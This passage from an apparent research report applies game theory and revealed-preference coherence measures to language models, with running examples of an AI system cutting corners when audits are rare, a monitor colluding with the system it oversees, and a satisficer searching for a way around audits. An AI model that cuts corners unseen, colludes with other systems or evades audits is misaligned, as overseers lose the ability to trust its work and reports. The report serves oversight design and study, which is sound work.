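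These results matter for oversight because some proposals have AI models monitor one another, and UK AISI asks how to prevent a monitor from colluding with the system it watches. Suppose the two systems face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping quiet about each other's faults. If the number of tasks is known, perfectly rational systems would report each other from the start. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, they might keep quiet until the last task.

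### Wrong guesses about the other player

In the models so far, agents choose imperfectly but may understand the other side well. **Level-k** models reverse this. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player picks its best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player its best response to a level-1 player, and so on. Each player above level 0 maximises perfectly but assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than it does. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) explains that in the related cognitive-hierarchy model, a player instead expects a mixture of all lower levels.

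In the audit example, suppose neither side knows the other's plans and both choose at random at level 0. The overseer thinks an audit is worthwhile if the system cuts corners at least half the time, but not if it works honestly. Systems at levels 1 and 2 then expect frequent audits and work honestly. Overseers at levels 2 and 3 expect honest work and stop auditing. Systems at levels 3 and 4 expect no audits and cut corners, while those at levels 5 and 6 expect audits and work honestly again.

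Deeper reasoning therefore does not make a system steadily safer or steadily more dangerous. This bears on UK AISI's question about what "more capable" should mean when one AI model oversees another. If it means reasoning more steps ahead, a small gain in capability can make an honest system cut corners, and a further gain can make it honest again. The overseer can avoid this problem by committing to an audit rate and announcing it credibly. The system then does not have to guess the rate, and at every level from 1 upwards it works honestly once the rate exceeds 0.10.

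### Limits on search, computing and experience

Simon's satisficer, which takes the first option that reaches a preset level, resembles an agent with a tolerance of ε, but it doesn't need to know the best available option because it never compares others with it. If its level is 0 in the audit example, honest work always qualifies, and cutting the corner qualifies only while p is at most 0.10. Above that rate, the satisficer works honestly, as an ideal agent would. If its level is 0.5, honest work never qualifies, and cutting the corner stops qualifying once p exceeds 0.05. The satisficer then keeps searching, perhaps until it finds a way around the audit.

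Russell and Subramanian credit Simon's approach with describing real decision-makers well, but they point out that it gave designers no general standard to aim for. They propose one, called **bounded optimality**. A perfectly rational agent follows the best possible function from what it has observed to what it does:

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E),

where V is the average utility that the function f achieves over a set of environments E. In tournament chess, no program on a personal computer can do this, because a program that searched to the end of the game for the best move would run out of time. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine M can run, out of the set L_M of all such programs:

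l_opt = argmax_(l ∈ L_M) V(l, M, E).

Russell and Subramanian use a mail-sorting machine as an example. The machine can apply three rules for reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds. The 7-second rule finishes in time for only 30 per cent of letters, so its expected quality on its own is 0.21. The 5-second rule finishes in time for half of them, so its expected quality is 0.25. No sequence of the three rules does better, so the best program gains nothing from the 7-second rule, even though that rule has the highest quality.

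Errors of this kind are systematic and arise because computing takes time. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are audited at a rate of 2 per cent and the other half at 16 per cent. Cutting corners is worth 0.8 on the lightly audited tasks and −0.6 on the others, an average of 0.1. An agent that could tell them apart would cut corners only on the lightly audited tasks and average 0.4. But if the computing time needed to tell them apart lowers the agent's payoff by more than 0.3 a task, the best program cuts corners everywhere. An overseer could then get honest work on the heavily audited tasks just by labelling them. The debaters in complexity-theory proofs about debate resemble bounded-optimal agents.

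Limited computing affects beliefs as well as choices. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that we should not expect probabilities computed with limited resources to obey the laws of probability, because making them obey takes computation too. An agent that has not yet worked out that two statements are equivalent may give them different probabilities, and someone who knows they are equivalent can make a Dutch book against the agent.

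*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines rationality for agents that cannot calculate the right answer but repeatedly face similar problems. In one example, an agent chooses between a certain payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to a remote binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Standard decision theory can only recommend calculating the digit, even when no computer could do it. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

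Their agent gives an estimate of its reward with each choice and considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation:** in the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

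Suppose the agent faces the π choice repeatedly, with a new digit and a different certain payment each time. One hypothesis recommends the digit and predicts a reward of slightly less than one half. Another recommends the certain payment and predicts exactly that amount. Following either recommendation earns at least the predicted reward on average, so the agent has to raise its own estimate to at least the higher of the two predictions. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average, which requires learning to take the certain payment when that exceeds one half and the digit when it doesn't. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can efficiently identify an option with a guaranteed reward, its average reward eventually reaches at least that amount. In the limit, it therefore avoids Dutch books. In Newcomb's problem, it learns to take only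 the closed box. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma in which each cares only about the current round.

All these guarantees hold only in the limit. The theory puts rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, so suppose that in the audit example the agent gets 0 for being caught, 0.9 for honest work and 1 for cutting a corner unseen. At an audit rate of 0.12, cutting corners has an average reward of 0.88, and the agent eventually prefers honest work. But if a hypothesis predicts at least 0.95 for cutting corners, the rewards fall short of that only when the agent is audited, and five tests in a row go unaudited 53 per cent of the time. Even later, the agent has to keep testing the hypothesis, though less and less often. The agent makes most of its errors while it has little experience, so it makes sense for an overseer to audit heavily at the start.

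### Which model suits a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software then draws one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. This is the logit formula, with scores in place of expected utilities and 1/T in place of λ. The logit model therefore looks like the natural choice for a system that samples its outputs.

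But the resemblance means little unless the scores follow the payoffs. Suppose an agent answers the audit problem with a single token, and the gap between its two scores is always five times the difference in expected payoff. At an audit rate of 0.12, it cuts corners 27 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 12 per cent at 0.5 and 38 per cent at 2. A second agent has a gap of 3.9 in favour of honest work whatever the audit rate. At a temperature of 1, it cuts corners 2 per cent of the time at every audit rate, which is exactly a tremble. At a temperature of 2, it does so about 12 per cent of the time. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness from both agents, but a model that gave the worse option the higher score would then take it every time.

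An estimate of λ from a model's choices therefore mixes the model's responses to payoffs with the settings of the software that draws the tokens. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about its own estimates and notes that separating the two would take an experiment on the token scores. The estimates also depend on the units of payoff. If a tester multiplies all payoffs by 10, the fitted λ falls to a tenth, so an overseer cannot simply measure λ in a game for points and use it to set penalties elsewhere. When a model reasons at length before it acts, the noise may enter anywhere in the reasoning, and the last token may be almost certain by the time the model writes its decision.

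Some evidence fits a response to payoffs better than ideal play with occasional slips. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models at a temperature of 1 on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each player randomises so that the other is indifferent between the two choices, so changing a player's own prize should not affect how that player chooses. With reasoning switched on, all six models responded to their own prize, with estimated effects between 0.33 and 0.36, where equilibrium predicts zero. A logit response would produce an effect in this direction, but so might a wrong belief about the opponent.

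To separate such explanations, researchers can fit several models to the same choices and see which one best predicts new ones. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 144 games. It compares a model that combines level-k reasoning with logit noise against six others, including Nash play with a fixed error rate of 2 per cent, and scores each on games left out of the fitting. An overseer can also change the conditions and see whether the errors change with them:

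| Model | Source of error | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ε-best response | Tolerance for small losses | Raise the cost of the error: errors stop at a threshold |
| Logit response | Noise in weighing payoffs | Raise the cost: errors fall smoothly |
| Tremble | Slips unrelated to payoffs | Raise the cost: errors stay the same |
| Level-k | Wrong beliefs about others | Announce what the other side will do: errors disappear |
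| Satisficing | A search that stops early | Change the order of the options: choices change |
| Bounded optimality | The cost of computing | Allow more time or simplify the task: errors fall |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Lack of experience | Repeat the task with feedback: errors fall |

For a language model that makes a short, sampled choice, a reasonable first guess is a logit response with a tremble added, because the model responds to payoffs but can also slip for unrelated reasons. Suppose an overseer runs the audit problem 1,000 times at an audit rate of 0.12 and 1,000 times at 0.30. An agent with λ = 5 and no tremble cuts corners about 269 times in the first set and probably never in the second. An agent with a 2 per cent tremble and no logit noise cuts corners about 20 times in each set. An agent with both does so about 278 times in the first set and about 20 times in the second.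 Once the rate has levelled off like this, more audits no longer make the agent more honest.

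## Measuring the distance from coherent choice

To estimate a system's tolerance or noise, an overseer has to know what each option is worth to the system, and often she doesn't. She can still check whether any single probability measure or utility function could have produced its answers. But a test against the axioms is only pass or fail. Because a system that slips once in 10,000 choices fails it just as one that chooses at random does, she also needs a score for how far the answers are from coherent.

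Andrews bases his scores on representation theorems, which state that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective could explain it. If a set of answers satisfies the axioms, no further test of the same answers can show them to be irrational in that sense, although new answers still might. The tester doesn't need to know the right answers, because she only compares the model's answers with one another.

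### Probabilities: the largest sure loss

By de Finetti's theorem, incoherent probabilities always allow a Dutch book, and Andrews' score is the profit from the best one. Suppose a model has given probabilities p(E₁), ..., p(Eₙ) to n events. The bettor picks a stake bᵢ for each event, positive if he buys a bet on it from the model and negative if he sells one. The score is the largest profit he can guarantee:

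L(p) = max_b min_ω Σ bᵢ × (1ᵢ(ω) − p(Eᵢ)), with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here ω ranges over all possible outcomes, and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if event Eᵢ happens in ω and 0 if it doesn't. The limit on total stakes stops the bettor from raising his profit just by betting more. The problem is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

For example, a model might put the chance of rain at 0.6 and the chance of no rain at 0.5. The bettor sells the model both bets with stakes of 0.5. He collects 0.30 on rain and 0.25 on no rain, and he pays out 0.50 whatever the weather. He is certain to earn 0.05, and no other stakes guarantee more, so L is 0.05. (Worked examples in this section are original to this report unless a source is named.)

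The same program also detects other kinds of error. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.3 but rain with wind a probability of 0.4, the bettor buys a bet on rain and sells a bet on rain with wind, again with stakes of 0.5. He earns 0.05 if it stays dry or if it rains with wind, and 0.55 if it rains without wind, so L is again 0.05.

L measures how badly a bettor can exploit the model per unit staked, not how many errors it makes. A model that makes the 0.6 and 0.5 mistake about 100 unrelated events also scores 0.05, because the bettor has to spread the same total stake over more bets. The program also grows quickly when the events are unrelated, since 20 such events can turn out in about a million ways.

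### Choices: GARP and the CCEI

A model's preferences are seldom available as numbers, so a tester has to infer them from its choices. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) describes the standard method. An agent has a budget, sees the prices of some goods and buys a bundle of them. The bundle it buys is directly revealed preferred to any other bundle it could have afforded, and strictly so if the other bundle would have cost less. The **generalized axiom of revealed preference** (GARP) requires that if a chain of these comparisons leads from bundle X to bundle Y, then Y is not strictly directly revealed preferred to X.

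The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains them all. For every bundle, the function must rank some nearby bundle higher. Without this condition, a function that gave every bundle the same utility would explain any purchases.

Suppose a purchasing agent spends 10 a week on computing and storage. In the first week, a unit of computing costs 2 and a unit of storage costs 1, and the agent buys 4 units of computing and 2 of storage. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and it buys 2 units of computing and 4 of storage. Each week it spends 10 on its bundle when the other week's bundle would cost 8. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP.

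Afriat's **critical cost efficiency index** (CCEI) turns this into a score. The tester now counts a comparison only if the other bundle would have cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the other bundle always costs 80 per cent of what the agent spent, so the CCEI is 0.8. Andrews uses the shortfall, 1 − CCEI, as a penalty.

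*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) explains another score, the money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed in 2011. The index is the share of the agent's spending that a trader could extract. If the two sets of prices keep alternating, a trader can buy each bundle when it costs 8 and sell it to the agent when the agent would pay 10. The agent gets the same goods as before, and the trader makes 2 on each bundle, or 4 of the 20 the agent spends, so the index is 20 per cent.

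With more purchases there are many possible cycles, and the usual index is the mean or median over all those that violate GARP. Twenty-five purchases allow over a trillion cycles of length ten alone. Kader avoids listing them all by estimating the mean from random samples.

### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Many empirical papers take a CCEI of 0.8 to mean that the agent wastes 20 per cent of its income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies a goal the agent could have reached with less money. The goal can't be utility, because no utility function fits the choices, and his example shows that it can't be getting the same goods. An agent pays 1 for each of two bundles, which would have cost 0.8 and 0.5 at each other's prices. Swapping the prices would have saved 35 per cent, not the 20 per cent suggested by the CCEI of 0.8. The CCEI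 is 0.8 because the comparison at 0.8 drops out first, and losing one comparison is enough to break the cycle.

Polisson and Quah (2024) defend the index in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* by interpreting it more carefully. A score of 0.8 means that, under some utility function, the agent could never have saved more than about 20 per cent on any one purchase and been as well off. It also means that, under every well-behaved utility function, the agent could have saved about 20 per cent on at least one purchase. If an agent spends 10 a week for 100 weeks, a score of 0.8 therefore implies that it could have saved about 2 in at least one week, not that it wasted 200 in total.

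Echenique recommends this wording, so the two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about how useful the number is. The looser language is still in use, though. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) write in *Ever since Ellsberg* that a decision-maker may leave up to the missing fraction of the budget "on the table".

Even with the careful reading, the index ranks agents poorly. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice follows the first set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both score 0.8, although by this report's count Alice has five pairs of contradictory choices and Bob has 25. An AI system that slips occasionally could score the same as one that changes its mind every other time. In another of Echenique's examples, moving the two sets of tastes further apart raises the score from about 0.42 towards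 0.50.

These measures also have no natural pass mark. Echenique notes that the economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons". Echenique advises reporting several measures together, with their strengths and weaknesses.

### Ties, jumps and easy tests

The measures can disagree sharply. Suppose the purchasing agent makes the same first purchase as before, but in the second week it buys 3 units of computing and about 4 of storage, at a cost of about 11. The table shows the effect of small changes in the amount of storage.

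| Storage bought in week two | Cost of that bundle in week one | GARP | CCEI | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.99 | 9.99 | Fails | 0.999 | 14% |
| 4.00 | 10.00 | Fails | 1 | 14% |
| 4.01 | 10.01 | Holds | 1 | 0% |

If the agent buys exactly 4 units of storage, it could just have afforded the second bundle in the first week. Its choices violate GARP, but that comparison no longer counts once e is below 1, so the CCEI is still 1, the score for full consistency. The money pump index detects the violation, but it falls from 14 per cent to zero if the agent buys a hundredth of a unit more.

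Andrews prefers the CCEI for training because it changes smoothly with the agent's choices, and he shows how to avoid the problem with ties. Exact ties have probability zero if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range, the agent spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on the prices and budget in that question. Asking each question in a new session would help meet the last condition. Rounding prices to whole numbers could reintroduce ties.

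A trader may profit even from an agent that satisfies GARP. In an example from Polisson and Quah, a consumer buys one unit each of two goods when both cost 1, and two units of each when both cost 2. She satisfies GARP, but swapping the two purchases would have cut her spending from 10 to 8. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) proposes a broader money pump index, in which a trader exploits such patterns. Whether the consumer has lost anything depends on what she wants. Polisson and Quah suggest that the second purchase might be for a festival, when she values food more.

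All these scores also depend on which budgets the tester chooses. If prices stay the same and only the amount to spend changes, an agent that always spends everything cannot violate GARP. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the idea of comparing an agent with one that chooses at random to the economist Gary Becker. In 1987 Stephen Bronars used it to measure how often a test detects random choices. With the purchasing agent's original two budgets, an agent that picks a random point on each budget line passes 89 per cent of the time.

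A test based on more choices is much harder to pass by luck. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), random choices would pass one test based on two decisions 43 per cent of the time, but would pass a test of the full set of decisions only about twice in ten million. Dembo and colleagues used data from 154 people who divided money among three assets under widely varying budgets, and only 20 satisfied GARP perfectly. A score of 0.95 in an experiment like that can be better evidence of coherence than a perfect score on two budgets.

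Even then, random choice is an incomplete benchmark. Echenique describes two pairs of budgets on which random choice gives the same results, but an agent whose unstable tastes are the same for both pairs scores about 0.2 on one and has no violations on the other. Anyone comparing two models should therefore give them the same budgets.

### Beliefs and utilities together

A model could state coherent probabilities and make consistent purchases without basing the purchases on the probabilities. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) provides a test for both together, in which the agent buys tickets that each pay 1 if a particular event happens.

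Suppose tickets on rain cost 2 and tickets on dry weather cost 1. An agent with a budget of 10 buys 4 rain tickets and 2 dry ones. For the same day, but with the prices swapped and a budget of 20, it buys 4 rain tickets and 8 dry ones. These choices satisfy GARP, because the second bundle would have cost 16 at the first prices, which is over the first budget. But unless the agent likes risk, it would buy more rain tickets than dry ones at twice the price only if it thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. By the same reasoning, the second purchase makes sense only if it thought dry weather at least twice as likely as rain, so no single belief fits both purchases.

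Echenique and Saito's general condition applies to lists of comparisons, each between a larger payoff and a smaller one. A list is balanced if each event and each purchase appears as often on the larger side as on the smaller side. For every balanced list, the product of the larger payoffs' prices must not exceed the product of the smaller payoffs' prices. The unknown probabilities cancel out in a balanced list, so the tester needs only quantities and prices.

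In the example, one balanced list compares 4 rain tickets with 2 dry ones in the first purchase, and 8 dry tickets with 4 rain ones in the second. The prices of the larger payoffs are both 2, so their product is 4. The prices of the smaller payoffs are both 1, so their product is 1, and the condition fails.

Echenique and Saito prove that purchases meet the condition if and only if a single set of probabilities and a single utility function could explain them. Their result covers only money payoffs and agents that do not seek risk. To get a score, Andrews counts a comparison only if the larger payoff is still larger after it is multiplied by e. The score E is the largest e at which the condition holds, and the penalty is 1 − E. In the example, E is 0.5.

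People often pass the test for utility but fail the stricter test for expected utility. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) found that most of their subjects' choices fitted some utility function. The subjects also responded to prices in the direction expected utility predicts, but too weakly to be consistent with it.

The same economists' *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) instead scores an agent by how much a tester would have to adjust its beliefs, utilities or perceived prices to make its choices fit expected utility. Andrews points out that the only information a later version of this index takes from the agent's choices is the order of the payoffs. Small changes in a model's answers therefore usually leave the index unchanged, which makes it less useful for training.

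### One role at a time

All these tests assume that the answers come from one decision-maker. But developers and users often give a language model a role, and the model should choose differently as a cautious pension adviser than as a speculator. Andrews therefore recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency within it. He still counts it as a violation if the model answers the same problem differently when the tester rephrases it.

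Fixing the role makes the test fair, but it can hide a weakness that matters in use. Suppose a model will sell an asset for 8 as the cautious adviser and buy it for 10 as the speculator. The model may score perfectly in each role, yet a trader who can deal with both makes 2 each time. If one company uses the model in both roles with the same money, it should also test the two roles together.

### Training on the scores

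A perfect score doesn't mean the objective behind the answers is good. A software agent that divides its budget between testing and speed gets a CCEI of 1 whether it always spends everything on testing or always spends everything on speed. A model that puts the chance of rain in the Sahara tomorrow at 99 per cent and the chance of no rain at 1 per cent has an L of zero.

Andrews proposes training models on these scores. A developer would add L, 1 − CCEI or 1 − E to the other penalties used in training. A second model could look for choice problems on which the model being trained does badly. Andrews also cites Paleka and colleagues, who found that models with more consistent forecasts tend to forecast more accurately.

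The penalties cannot replace other training signals, though. A model that always splits its budget equally among the goods, whatever they cost, brings both 1 − CCEI and 1 − E to zero, even if its user needs only one of the goods. Andrews therefore proposes the penalties only as a supplement to other training.

This training helps an overseer who can check the system's aims, because a more coherent system is easier to forecast and steer. If she can't check them, she may end up with a system that pursues bad aims with fewer mistakes.

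The penalties may also remove behaviour worth keeping. Expected utility rules out ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which Andrews says some people might want in a system that faces real uncertainty. Training on 1 − E could remove this caution along with mistakes.

Preferential gaps raise a similar problem. The purchasing agent with a CCEI of 0.8 may have been unable to compare bundles with more computing to bundles with more storage. It could have picked arbitrarily in both weeks without going against any preference. Training on 1 − CCEI would push it to fill that gap, and some shutdown schemes depend on such gaps.

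## What tests of language models have found

When one option is plainly better than another, language models nearly always choose it. When two options are close, their choices often depend on which comes first, how the question describes them and what role the prompt assigns. Studies of similar models can therefore reach very different verdicts, depending on how many close calls they include and what they count as a violation. (Worked examples and conversions of published scores in this section are original to this report.)

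### Clear choices and close calls

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between financial portfolios. A typical question offered an expected return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10 per cent, or 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Seven of the models were open-weight, so the researchers could read the score each gave to each letter. For four of the five proprietary models, they had to estimate the probability of each letter from 20 to 50 answers per question.

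They asked each question with the options in both orders and, in most of the tests, averaged the two results to cancel out any bias toward the option listed first. The table shows some of the results. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Favours the clearly better portfolio | Transitivity | Treats identical portfolios alike | Unaffected by a worse third portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
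| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |

All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available. This is encouraging for schemes that assume dominance avoidance, although the test measures something slightly different. An agent that enjoys risk could rationally choose the riskier portfolio, and a model passes as long as it gives the better portfolio the higher probability.

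To test transitivity, the researchers checked how often a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Their text gives scores of 0.957 to 1.000, but their results also list 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. An agent that tossed a coin for the last comparison would score 0.5. Some of Haiku's intransitive choices may be sampling noise, because its rankings come from 25 answers per question. A model that picks one portfolio 55 per cent of the time will pick the other more often in about 31 per cent of batches of 25 answers.

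The models did much worse when both letters stood for the same portfolio. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 gave practically all the probability to one letter. Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in this, since either letter leads to the same portfolio. But their appendix shows that position also affected choices between different portfolios, which contradicts their statement that it matters only when the portfolios are identical. For the open-weight models, they counted how often a model stuck to the same position after two different portfolios swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better. It happened in 14 per cent of comparisons where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42 per cent where the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own standards. For Llama 3.1 (70B), the last figure was 59 per cent.

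A choice between options that a model rates almost equally may matter a great deal to its user. Suppose an AI purchasing agent is almost indifferent between two storage contracts, but only one keeps the data in the country. If the agent tends to take the first contract on the list, the order of the list can determine where the data is stored, and a supplier can win the business by being listed first.

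The last column measures independence of irrelevant alternatives. The researchers added a third portfolio, worse than both others, and checked whether the odds between the original two stayed the same. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. If the odds had been even, the model would then pick one portfolio 94 per cent of the time. But if they had been 1,000 to 1, they could fall to 65 to 1 and the model would still almost always make the same choice. A low score therefore shows that the strength of a preference is unstable, but doesn't show that the preference reverses.

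These last two scores also favour indecisive models, since an agent that answered at random would get a perfect 1 on both. Llama 3.1 (8B) has the best scores in the table, but it responded least to return and risk, about forty times more weakly than Gemma 4. Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of this Llama model to make the same trade-off between return and risk with increasing strength. The third-portfolio score fell from 0.95 for the weakest version to 0.50 for the strongest.

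Training can reduce position bias. The same researchers trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards a chosen attitude to risk and penalised it for letting position affect its answers. Its score on identical portfolios rose from 0.84 to about 0.99. This result is encouraging for developers who know which irrelevant feature to penalise.

### Reasoning before answering

Models that reason before they answer appear to be more coherent. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models with reasoning switched on complied more, across families and sizes. The tests worked as follows:

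- **Completeness:** the model compares two options in both orders and must pick the same one each time. An answer such as "incomparable" is a violation.
- **Transitivity:** the model compares three options in pairs. In one example, the options are a lie that saves a life, silence that costs a life and a truth that costs a life.
- **Continuity:** the model chooses between a certain $20 and a gamble that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five, the model should switch only once.
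- **Independence:** the model chooses between two options, and then again after the tester has mixed both with the same third outcome. Its preference should not reverse.

In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so the questions had right answers. In the continuity example, the gamble is worth more than $20 on average when p exceeds 50 per cent, so a model that can calculate an average will switch only once. Part of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from better arithmetic rather than more stable preferences.

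When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing between portfolios, the bias towards one position grew in all four and also changed direction in Qwen3 (8B). Reasoning generally made the models respond more strongly to the portfolios too, so a fair comparison has to divide the bias by the strength of that response. This gives the extra return that would just offset the advantage of the favoured position.

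| Model | Value of the favoured position, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 4.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 1.0 point | 1.9 points (other position) |

The figures are percentage points of risk-adjusted return. The bias grew in every model even by this measure. A model trained to reason at length differs from one merely told to explain itself, so the two studies do not flatly contradict each other. But an overseer cannot assume that an answer will be more coherent whenever the model writes text before answering.

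### Bets and trades against models

A tester can also try to exploit a model directly. Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) built Dutch books from models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their cyclic preferences. Their work shows that models' answers contain exploitable patterns, but not how often an overseer would encounter one, because that depends on how hard someone looks.

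*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes three ways to test a model for a Dutch book. The tester can describe the same event in two ways and check whether the model gives it two different probabilities. She can ask about six events, each contained in the next, and check whether a narrower event ever gets a higher probability than a wider one. Or she can ask about an event and its opposite and check whether the two probabilities add up to 1. Each test is pass or fail, because a bettor with any sure profit can increase it without limit by raising the stakes. A model therefore fails the third test whether it gives an event and its opposite 50 and 50.1 per cent or 90 per cent each. As a result, the number of failures can look alarming even if the sure loss per dollar staked is tiny.

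Paleka and colleagues (2025) measured how inconsistent models' forecasts were. They asked for logically linked forecasts, such as forecasts of an event and its opposite, or of two events separately and together. They then calculated how much making the forecasts consistent was certain to improve the model's score, whatever happened. The forecasts in the earlier coin example, 60 per cent for heads and 70 per cent for tails, could be improved in this way. According to Andrews, they found substantial inconsistency even in models that reasoned at length.

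Paleka and colleagues found a link between consistency and accuracy, which could help an overseer compare forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes. But the link does not show that forcing a model to be consistent would make it more accurate, since a better model may be better at both.

A model can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose it puts the chance of a merger at 60 per cent today, but its own expectations about tomorrow's news imply an average forecast of 50 per cent tomorrow. A bettor who knows this can trade with the model today and again after the news. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that if D is the distance between the two forecasts and the model cannot lose more than it has, the bettor can be certain of winning at most D/(1 + D) of the model's starting wealth. Here D is 0.1, so the limit is about 9 per cent. Kim and colleagues (2026), cited by Andrews,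 found this kind of drift in real models, whose forecasts under repeated sampling did not average out to their current forecast. Training the models to be consistent with themselves reduced the problem.

Tak and colleagues asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell an object, such as a mug, and the highest price they would pay for it. On average, every model tested would pay more for the object than it would sell it for, whereas people usually ask for more than they would pay. A trader could profit by buying the object from the model and selling it back at the higher price. But the researchers asked for the two prices in separate questions and nobody traded, so a model with a record of the first sale might refuse to buy the object back.

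### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a random-utility model to the answers. According to Andrews, they found that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility, but sometimes have unappealing goals. If this holds up, an overseer would have reason to treat capable models as having something like a stable set of values, and to worry about what those values are.

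A random-utility model gives each outcome an average utility and adds noise to every comparison. If three outcomes have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with logit noise and a precision of 1, the system chooses the first over the second 73 per cent of the time, the second over the third 73 per cent, and the first over the third 88 per cent. If the first two rates stayed the same but the system chose the first over the third only half the time, no three utilities could reproduce its answers. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs, so a good fit with just 100 utilities would be strong evidence that the answers have a common structure.

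The evidence is weaker than it looks if the tester averages over both orders of each question. A language model that always picks the first option then appears to choose each outcome in a pair half the time. The fitted utility model gives every outcome the same utility and fits perfectly, although the answers reflect no preferences. In practice, position decides only some of the answers, so the fitted utilities can still contain real information. But they describe an average over both orders, while a user normally asks once, in a single order. Buchanan and Foster averaged in this way before they tested transitivity, so their high scores are also weaker evidence than they look.

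A model forced to answer A or B cannot show whether it is indifferent or unable to compare the options, because both cases can produce answers split evenly between the two. A tester could distinguish the two cases by improving one option slightly, as with the extra dollar on the Fabergé egg. Tak and colleagues allowed the answer "Indifferent" but counted "incomparable" as a violation, so a preferential gap is a mistake by definition in their test. An overseer cannot learn from either design whether a model has the incomplete preferences that some shutdown schemes rely on.

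The portfolio experiment partly tests the claim about size, since it includes two pairs of models that differ mainly in size. Transitivity rose from 0.957 in Qwen3 (8B) to 0.983 in Qwen3 (14B), and from 0.994 in the smaller Llama model to 1.000 in the larger one. But when the researchers presented the portfolios as a compact list, the smaller Llama model scored 1.000 and the larger one 0.963. The larger model in each pair also showed more position bias when choosing between identical portfolios. These results support the claim as a tendency at most, and only for portfolios.

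The quality of the fit also depends on the questions. The utilities that Buchanan and Foster fitted to the open-weight models' scores explained between 89 and 98 per cent of the variation on questions chosen to differ widely in return and risk, but between 48 and 71 per cent on randomly chosen questions. Widely spaced options make a fit look better because there is more variation to explain. A single measure of fit therefore doesn't establish how well the utilities would predict choices between options that are closer together.

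### Wording, roles and moods

Even a good fit may hold only for the prompt that produced it. Buchanan and Foster asked the open-weight models the same questions in three slightly different phrasings. One version, for example, said "select" instead of "choose". All the models still favoured clearly better portfolios, but their attitude to risk could change a great deal.

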